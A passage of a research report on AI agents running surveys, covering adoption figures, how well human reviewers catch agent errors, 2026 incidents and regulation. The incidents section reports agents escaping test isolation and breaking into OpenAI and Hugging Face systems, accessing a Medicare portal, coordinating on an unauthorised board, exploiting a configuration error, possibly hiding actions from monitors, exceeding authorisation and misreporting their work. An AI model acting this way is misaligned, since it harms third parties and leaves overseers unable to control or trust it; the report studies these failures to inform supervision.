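In organisations where OpenAI could identify employees' job titles, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens, compared with 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff. Data and analytics staff are the closest group in the study to survey researchers. At least 15.2% of those counted must have used Codex, because non-users have a share of zero and nobody's share can exceed 100%. The calculation leaves out anyone who used neither product, so the percentage of all data and analytics staff who used Codex could be lower.

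Agent use in other departments can rise quickly once an employer pushes for it. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI gave its staff training, unlimited use and help from colleagues who build the product. Market research firms could offer training and perhaps pay for unlimited use, but few could provide comparable in-house help.

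Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, give a broader picture of personal use. They studied the agent in Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, where most of them worked. The records cover July to October 2025. From a random sample of 100,000 agent users, they sorted requests into 90 tasks:

- Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media and entertainment 16%, and shopping 10%.
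- Personal use accounted for 55%, professional use for 30% and education for 16%.
- The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises.

The research category made up 8% of requests, but it covers finding, summarising and analysing existing information. None of the listed tasks involves recruiting participants or running a survey. Some survey work may have been counted as document, form or spreadsheet editing, but the list suggests that collecting new data from people was too rare to need its own category.

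Early adopters heavily influenced these results. People who received Comet on its first day were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone, and on average made nine times as many agent requests. Projecting from the first group to the public would have greatly overestimated use.

### How long agents run and when people step in

Agents mostly work in short bursts. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic. Only the longest turns grew noticeably. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. In the Stanford coin-flip experiments, waiting for 40 participants took 25 to 48 minutes, so an agent that collected the data in a single turn would have run about as long as those longest turns, or longer. A scaffold can avoid such a long turn by prompting the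 agent every few minutes to check on the study.

Short turns can still add up to a lot of work. A newer Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours on one day in June. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours in a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

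People are also asking agents to do bigger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and the figures count requests whether or not the agent completed them. OpenAI's own agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours in October. Requests also tended to get smaller during a conversation, and the first was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to hand over the main job and then ask for corrections, much as a researcher would with an agent in the middle form of the forecast.

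As the opening section described, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners and also interrupt more often. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to ask for approval or confirmation.

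Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is more encouraging than the result of the computer benchmark, in which agents tended to guess instead of asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent running a survey would also need to recognise when a decision affects respondents, even if the command is simple.

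Human involvement was less common in more complex work. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude made these classifications and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares of calls involving a person are probably lower.

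Some of the most independent agents did routine work with little at stake, such as checking whether computer systems were running. Others reminded people about meetings they were due to attend. Sending a reminder to complete a survey is technically almost the same task, but the recipient may have decided not to take part.

### Agents that companies have put into production

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the developers of 20 agent systems and collected 306 responses to an online questionnaire for people who build agents. Most of the results in their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

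Of the 60 builders who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Each of these steps is much smaller than one of the twelve stages of a survey. Building one online form could take dozens of steps, so an agent that ran a whole study unattended would be far outside normal practice in this sample.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance. One system, which prepares requests for an insurer to approve medical treatment, checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then looks for risks. The agent decides how to carry out each part but can't change the sequence. A survey company could build an agent the same way, with fixed stages for the questionnaire, the test and the launch. That would also address agents' tendency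 in the reliability tests to choose sensible actions but take them in a different order each time.

Builders often chose these limits deliberately. They ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main challenge, and they often gave agents read-only access or had experts approve what the agent proposed. About half of the systems served the company's own employees. Mistakes there do less harm, and someone who knows the work can notice them. Survey respondents are outsiders, so the first survey agents in regular use may well never contact them.

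The sample has clear weaknesses. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and events about agents, and some of the systems were still pilots. Even in a random sample, 60 answers would give the 68% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The data are also a year old, and newer models can work for longer. Pan and colleagues present the percentages as evidence of how developers approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

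### What one company's records leave out

Each provider has records of only its own customers' use. If a researcher drafts questions with Claude and analyses the answers with Codex, both providers record part of the project, but neither can see all of it. Many published studies also rely on American platforms. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that evidence on Chinese and other platforms is scarce, and instead examines 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents. These tools can work with models from several companies, so they show what agents could do across providers. But a published tool may have no users, just as the existence of Prolific's connector doesn't show how many studies agents have launched.

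Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests on its public interface belong to the same task. If a survey platform used Claude to publish a study, message participants and download the results, Anthropic might see three unrelated actions. It also cannot tell whether someone at the platform reviewed the questionnaire before Claude received the command, or whether the study was a test.

Counting tool calls also gives more weight to long jobs. If agents did equal numbers of programming jobs with 300 calls each and survey jobs with 30 calls each, surveys would be half of the jobs but only 9% of the calls. Software's share of nearly 50% of calls therefore probably overstates its share of the jobs people give to agents.

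### Surveys and market research

Companies already sell agents or AI tools for most stages of a survey. Qualtrics offers them to research teams, Prolific lets agents launch studies, and CloudResearch has an AI interviewer. The companies' product pages are evidence that these tools are available, but not that they work well or that many researchers use them.

There seems to be no independent count of how many survey researchers use agents. The most direct figure is still from the Qualtrics poll in the third quarter of 2025, in which 15% of market researchers said they were actively using them. OpenAI's records from nine months later show a similar minimum, 15.2%, for data and analytics staff. The agreement means little, because the poll relied on what people told a seller of research software, while OpenAI's records cover a single product.

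Usage records suggest that professions that commission and run surveys, such as academia and marketing, are among the more active users of agents. In Comet, digital technology was the largest occupational group, with 28% of agent users, followed by academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship. EMARKETER notes that people in marketing and sales made up 7.2% of agent users and had the highest use relative to their numbers. These figures don't separate marketers who ask an agent to test a questionnaire from those who ask it to summarise social media posts.

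*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates agent adoption by occupation from agent configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but lower in occupations that require at least a master's degree than in those that require a bachelor's. It was most strongly linked to whether current AI tools could handle the occupation's tasks. That varies within survey research, where an agent can write analysis code far more easily than it can judge whether a question will offend someone. GitHub mostly attracts people who write code, so these results are weak evidence about researchers who work only with a survey platform and a spreadsheet.

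Panel companies could fill much of this gap. Prolific knows whether a study arrived through its website or its programming interface, and could publish the share arriving through the interface each month. Ordinary scripts use the interface too, so the company would also need to ask customers at launch whether an agent prepared the study and whether a person approved it. The answers would be better evidence on the middle form of the forecast than another poll of executives.

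### Measuring today's use against the three tests

The weak form requires a quarter of the people who run surveys for work to use an agent regularly for at least one step. The two available figures are rough and put use at around 15%, but neither establishes regular use, and OpenAI's covers work of any kind. Reaching 25% by the end of 2029 would take growth of only two thirds in a little over three years, and the number of Codex users grew fivefold in six months. The weak form will probably come true, and it could already be true among researchers who write code.

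For the middle form, the share of studies matters more than the share of users. It can be estimated as a × b × s, where a is the share of research teams that use agents for whole studies, b is the share of their routine studies they hand over, and s is the number of routine studies they run relative to the average team. McKinsey's results suggest that a is at most about 10%. If those teams handed over half of their routine studies and ran twice as many as average, agents would run 10% of all routine studies. That estimate is generous, because a company scaling agents in marketing may use them for advertisements and not for surveys.

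Agents would run a quarter of all studies if half of research teams handed over half of their studies, or if a quarter of teams did so and ran twice as many studies as average. The second case is more plausible, since large research companies run many similar studies and have the most to gain. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, so a quarter of research teams could be using them by the end of 2029. It is less certain that these teams would trust agents with half of their studies, including recruiting, when most large companies in the PYMNTS research would not let agents do more than read a directory.

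The strong form is much further from its threshold. TCS's 10% is the share of companies that let agents decide without sign-off in several functions, which need not include research. More companies may allow this in a single function, but the decisions could be as minor as sorting customer messages. Only one of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth had an agent that could explore freely, and its developers confined it to an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

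## How well people supervise agents: studies and incidents

The earlier calculations assumed that a person who spends eight hours on an agent's study finds every failure. Suppose instead that an expert needs six hours to check a study and catches 80% of serious errors. A company whose agents run 100 studies a month then needs 600 hours of checking a month, which is nearly four full-time reviewers. If 10% of the studies contain a serious error, 100 of every 1,000 are faulty, and 20 of those pass the check.

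### Checking every study, a sample or the riskiest ones

The company could save time by checking only a random share s of the studies. If there are N studies with an average of e errors each, and reviewers spend h hours on each study they check and catch a share d of its errors, checking takes N × s × h hours and N × e × (1 − s × d) errors pass. Checking a random fifth of the studies cuts the hours by 80%, but 84 errors pass, compared with 20 when every study is checked.

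Risk-based checking concentrates reviewers' hours on studies where an error is more likely or would do more harm, such as those with a new type of questionnaire, vulnerable respondents or large payments. The table is based on the assumptions that the riskiest fifth of studies contains 60% of the errors and that a one-hour check of any other study catches 40% of its errors.

| Method | Expert hours a month, for 100 studies | Serious errors that pass, per 1,000 studies |
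|---|---|---|
| Check every study for six hours | 600 | 20 |
| Check a random fifth | 120 | 84 |
| Check the riskiest fifth | 120 | 52 |
| Check the riskiest fifth, and spend one hour on each of the others | 200 | 36 |

The last method takes a third of the hours of a full check and lets through almost twice as many errors. That may be acceptable if the remaining errors are mostly in studies where they do little harm. The method depends on the company knowing which studies are risky. If the company chooses no better than chance, the fifth it labels riskiest contains only 20% of the errors, and 52 errors get through instead of 36.

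Adding a small random sample to risk-based checking can reveal errors in studies that looked safe. It also works well for finding faults that many studies share. Suppose a mistake in a template spoils 5% of studies. If reviewers notice it in 80% of the affected studies they check, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one case among 50 random studies (1 − 0.96^50), and they can then correct all the others. Agents that use the same model and scaffold are likely to share faults, so sampling may work better than the table suggests. But checking a study after it has closed can't protect respondents who have already taken part.

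### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 80% is probably an overestimate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges while treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or make changes.

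They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. If survey reviewers missed defects at the same rate, 61 of the 100 faulty studies would pass even though someone had checked each one.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. A survey company should therefore probably choose reviewers for their knowledge of research rather than their familiarity with the tool.

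People's attention also seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task. The gap also fits what a regular AI user told them in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

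Participants who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that the others would have found the defect with five more minutes. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, while confidence was high either way.

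After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice. A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting known errors in some of the studies they check, which would also measure what share of errors they catch.

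A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because some errors are hard for everyone. People fixed 8% of the silent defects on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. For an equal mix of defects from those two tasks, one reviewer would catch 41.5%. Two reviewers working independently would catch 15% of the hard defects and 94% of the easy ones, or 55% overall. They would catch 66% if each had a 41.5% chance of catching every defect.

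The participants in this laboratory experiment were aged 19 to 35 and had no responsibility for the software afterwards. People who have to answer to a client might check more carefully. But real surveys could also be harder to check than the tasks in the experiment. A third of those tasks contained a silent defect, while errors in a routine survey should be rarer, which makes it harder to stay alert. Each task also came with a written list of requirements, and nobody can write a complete list of what makes a questionnaire good.

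### Automation bias

Researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read case files and made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

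*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval screen with a large "approve" button and a long "reject" form would discourage corrections in the same way. Reviewers of a questionnaire should be able to change a question as easily as they can accept it.

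Other results are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw advice, sometimes from an AI. The rate of automation bias, defined as dropping one's own answer for incorrect AI advice, was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

These low rates are compatible with the programmers' failure to fix 61% of defects because the tasks were very different. The cadets and the public could compare the machine's answer with their own, while the programmers started from finished code and had to notice something missing. *What is Human in Judgment?* covers only the error of acting on wrong advice, not the error of missing a problem that the machine didn't report. Someone who approves an agent's survey faces the second kind of error much more often. The comparison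 gives some indirect support to Wu and colleagues' advice that researchers should write the first version of a protocol themselves, since they could then compare the agent's version with their own.

### A company where output doubled

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

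The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Under cautious assumptions, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about half to the developers' use of AI. The rest may reflect other changes at the company. The table shows what happened to review.

| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to the start | 1 | 2.0 |
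| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The amount of careful review therefore rose even though its share fell. If the shares apply to the same period as the growth, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, the number without one quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed at all grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

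It is uncertain how much harm this did. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, nor did they follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss many defects and all long-term maintenance problems. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slower one. Unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories made this company an unusually favourable place for AI.

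Reviewers at a survey company could face the same pressure, and their mistakes would be harder to repair. If the company finds a misleading question the day after people answer it, it has to throw away the answers and pay for new ones, whereas developers can reverse a faulty change.

Public code repositories show a similar but less regular pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when contributors were suitably weighted. It may therefore have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents.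 Reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of their changes, down from about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any use of AI agents.

Reviewers also use AI to cope with the volume. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved most attention, a form of risk-based checking in which a model identifies the risks. Most still edited or verified the AI's comments. But a model that ranks the risks may miss the same things as the model that did the work. In Explore Science's psychology studies, misconceptions often survived several rounds of review by other agents.

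### More code, fewer extra releases

If review and other human work limit what a company can finish, faster agents will add less than their speed suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who didn't. Those who took them up saved 40% more code changes with tools that complete lines of code, 140% more once they also had interactive agents, and 180% more with autonomous ones.

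According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the 180% rise in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, output is Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3), where A is the work AI does and H is human effort. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by at most 26%. The equal weights are assumed here for illustration, but the 24% figure is close to the 30% increase in releases.

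The same limit would apply to surveys if agents could draft questionnaires in minutes but people still had to approve them, deal with complaints and decide what to do with the results. This makes it less likely that the number of studies will rise in proportion to agents' speed. The middle form of the forecast is unaffected because it concerns the share of studies that agents mostly run, and a company could use agents for most of its studies while running only slightly more than before.

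However, treating every human bottleneck as waste is risky. A company can quickly raise its output by dropping human review, and for a while its figures may look as good as those of the software company that doubled its output.

### Approving each action or stepping in when needed

Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which case people who check less may be checking more intelligently.

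The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise from 5% to about 9% of turns is large in relative terms, but it leaves about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users also mostly interrupt over problems they can see, such as missing context or a slow agent. People with more agent experience did no better on silent defects, which have no visible signs. Experience may teach people to react well to visible trouble without helping them find hidden errors.

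The timing of approvals also affects how useful they are. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Asking for confirmation during the task, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early mistake spoils the steps that depend on it, so finding it early saves time. The results don't establish that participants caught more errors.

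Too many approval requests make supervision worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times per study. At 100 studies a month, that is 20,000 requests, and a person who spends ten seconds on each needs 56 hours. If the agent asks only about the questionnaire, the launch and the report, the same 56 hours allow 11 minutes for each decision, which is enough to read a short questionnaire but not to check an analysis.

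Someone who reviews an agent's requests one at a time can miss their combined effect, even when reading each one carefully. For example, an agent might have permission to read the list of participants and to export the survey answers. If it combines the two in one file, it links names to answers that the consent form described as anonymous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases that links the request to the agent's earlier actions and the relevant rule, and shows the combined consequence.

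Many people seem willing to approve with much less information. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells AI software to companies, 72% said they would approve AI decisions without seeing the reasoning. Dataiku benefits if companies worry about this, and people's answers to a poll may differ from what they do at work. Approving without seeing the reasoning is also sometimes reasonable. A researcher can judge a questionnaire better by reading the questions than by reading the agent's reasons for choosing them. The reasoning matters more for an analysis, because a researcher can't tell from the final number whether the agent dropped inconvenient responses.

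### Incidents in 2026

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened at AI companies while they were testing and training their own models. These incidents are useful here mainly because of how long people took to notice them.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. No one at OpenAI acted at the time on any records the agent left. The missing safeguard was an alert that someone would see in time to respond.

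A larger incident followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models, during internal tests of their hacking abilities, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the incident also affected four other services, which it does not name.

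The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its later technical report. The test environment's isolation had failed, and the models were running with reduced safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would need 583 hours, almost as long as the monthly checking of 100 surveys described at the start of this section. Only software could have read them all in time, and a person would still have had to act on any warning it gave.

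OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI noticed the problem itself. A limited group of staff was using a model built for long tasks, and the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things that nobody wanted. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these kinds of failure, so the company paused access and used the cases to build new tests. A research company could run a similar trial by having an agent conduct studies with the company's own staff as respondents before it contacts the public.

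### Pauses and a withheld release

In response to the summer's events, OpenAI announced in August that it would pause reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September, the date OpenAI gives for the incident. OpenAI reacted much faster than it had in July, which suggests that the new monitoring helped, although the September incident was also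 smaller and came when everyone was watching for one.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Before that, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI also says it found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors.

Outside reviewers were less reassuring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes findings that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that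 affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A company's reviewers can't catch actions that are hidden from them, however many reviewers it employs, so the monitoring itself needs outside checks.

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done. A survey agent that exceeds its authorisation could change the reward or invite the wrong people, and one that describes its work inaccurately would mislead the person approving the report. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, less than two months after that decision.

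Tests give conflicting evidence on whether newer models stay within their limits. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the opposite order in a simulation. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra, running without OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse, carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers noticed the attacks, which had no real targets.

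The two tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model, so both results may be correct. One good score from a model's developer is therefore not enough reason for a research company to remove an approval step. The company should test the agent on the limits that matter in its own work, such as a budget the agent must not exceed or a group it must not contact.

### How far the incidents apply to surveys

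The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We can't calculate a rate from this number without knowing the total number of agent runs. If it represents 100 incidents, the rate would be one in 10,000 over a million runs, or one in a million over a hundred million runs. OpenAI found many of these cases by going back and looking for them, so a company that reports none may have safer agents or may not have searched.

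The tests do have a known number of runs, but their rates come from unusual conditions. The developers or testers had often removed safeguards, and the tasks involved hacking or were deliberately hard to complete honestly. Access to another company's systems would do little to help an agent ask 500 people about library opening hours, so the July attack is poor evidence of how often a survey agent would do something harmful.

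The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence about supervision. Hugging Face discovered it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, even though OpenAI has specialist staff and strong reasons to watch its agents. In a survey, the outsider most likely to notice a problem is a respondent, who may close the page without reporting it. The staff of AI Village caught their agents' false promises to participants because they happened to be reading the drafts. A company running 100 studies a month could not count on someone happening to read them.

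Panel companies could supply the missing rate for surveys, because participants can complain to them directly. If they recorded which studies an agent prepared, they could publish the number of complaints per 1,000 of those studies next to the figure for studies that people prepared themselves.

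## Rules and supervision arrangements for agent-run research

Existing rules place duties on the people and organisations that run a study, and those duties still apply when software does the work. If a town library's agent sends 500 residents a misleading survey question about Sunday opening and underpays half of them, the residents will complain to the library, because the agent has no money or legal standing.

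A Canadian tribunal has applied the same principle to a chatbot. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government from the team that tested agents' reliability, cites the case and treats the principle as established. That is slightly too strong, because the tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia and does not bind courts elsewhere, but few organisations would want to rely on the airline's argument.

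### Duties that already apply to surveys

| Duty | Who answers for it | Where it applies in the twelve-step project |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review and consent | The lead researcher and their institution | Step 5, and again if the questions or procedure change |
| Data protection | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Mainly steps 8 to 12 |
| The recruitment platform's terms | The account holder | Steps 6 to 10 |
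| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | The provider of the AI system | Steps 8 and 9, if the system talks or writes to respondents |

Whether a survey needs ethics review depends on who runs it and why. In the United States, federal rules cover research that the government funds or conducts, and universities often review other studies too. Surveys of adults often qualify for a lighter procedure if the answers could not identify or harm anyone. These rules often don't cover a company's market research or a library's survey about its own service, in which case nobody outside the organisation has to check the questionnaire before it goes out.

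Ethics committees normally approve a fixed protocol, and researchers have to ask again before changing it. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that rewrites questions between rounds or an AI interviewer that composes follow-ups. One possible solution comes from the Stanford coin-flip experiments, where one approval covered nine studies in which the agents could change only the sequences. For an AI interviewer, a committee could similarly approve a range of topics, a maximum length and a list of forbidden subjects. The consent form should still name a person to contact.

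Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the library would need a legal basis for using personal data, could collect only what its purpose requires, and would have to tell respondents who receives their data. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may receive the answers, and the library would need a contract limiting how the company uses them. Respondents can ask for a copy of their data and sometimes for its deletion, so the library would have to know where the agent stored it.

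The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Withholding a one-dollar payment probably doesn't qualify, but getting someone expelled from a panel they rely on for income might. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French data protection authority, CNIL, has published a note on AI agents.

A recruitment platform's terms are a contract with the account holder. These terms commonly set a minimum rate of pay and limit the reasons for rejecting a submission. If an agent wrongly rejects 50 people, the researcher who gave it access has to correct the error and may lose the account.

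### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In surveys, it clearly covers an AI interviewer, and probably an agent that answers respondents' messages, but probably not a fixed form that an agent only drafted. The Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

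The Act's article on human oversight is more demanding. It requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start applying. The new dates are:

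- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and access to public services.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The amending law cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as its reasons. It also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which is after the forecast's deadline.

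Most surveys would fall outside the high-risk rules even without a delay, because ordinary questions to adults, such as about library hours, are not among the listed high-risk uses. A survey could come under the rules if it helped an employer choose between job applicants, or if a voice interviewer inferred respondents' emotions from their tone. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption might cover a university's own experimental system, but it would not cover a commercial survey agent sold to many customers.

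The amended Act mentions agents by name only in a list of technologies that helps define what outside assessors of high-risk systems may examine. A more relevant change is that organisations using any AI system no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding. A survey company therefore has a weaker duty than before to train the people who supervise its agents.

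### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has published more specific guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make particular people accountable, add technical controls and prepare the agent's users. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

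One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can divide work by risk. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

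In a survey, the agent could correct spelling in a draft by itself, but would need approval to publish the study. It would pass a message from a distressed respondent to a person without replying. The proportion of tasks handled in each of these ways would differ from that at Dayos, because a survey invitation can't be undone as easily as a password reset.

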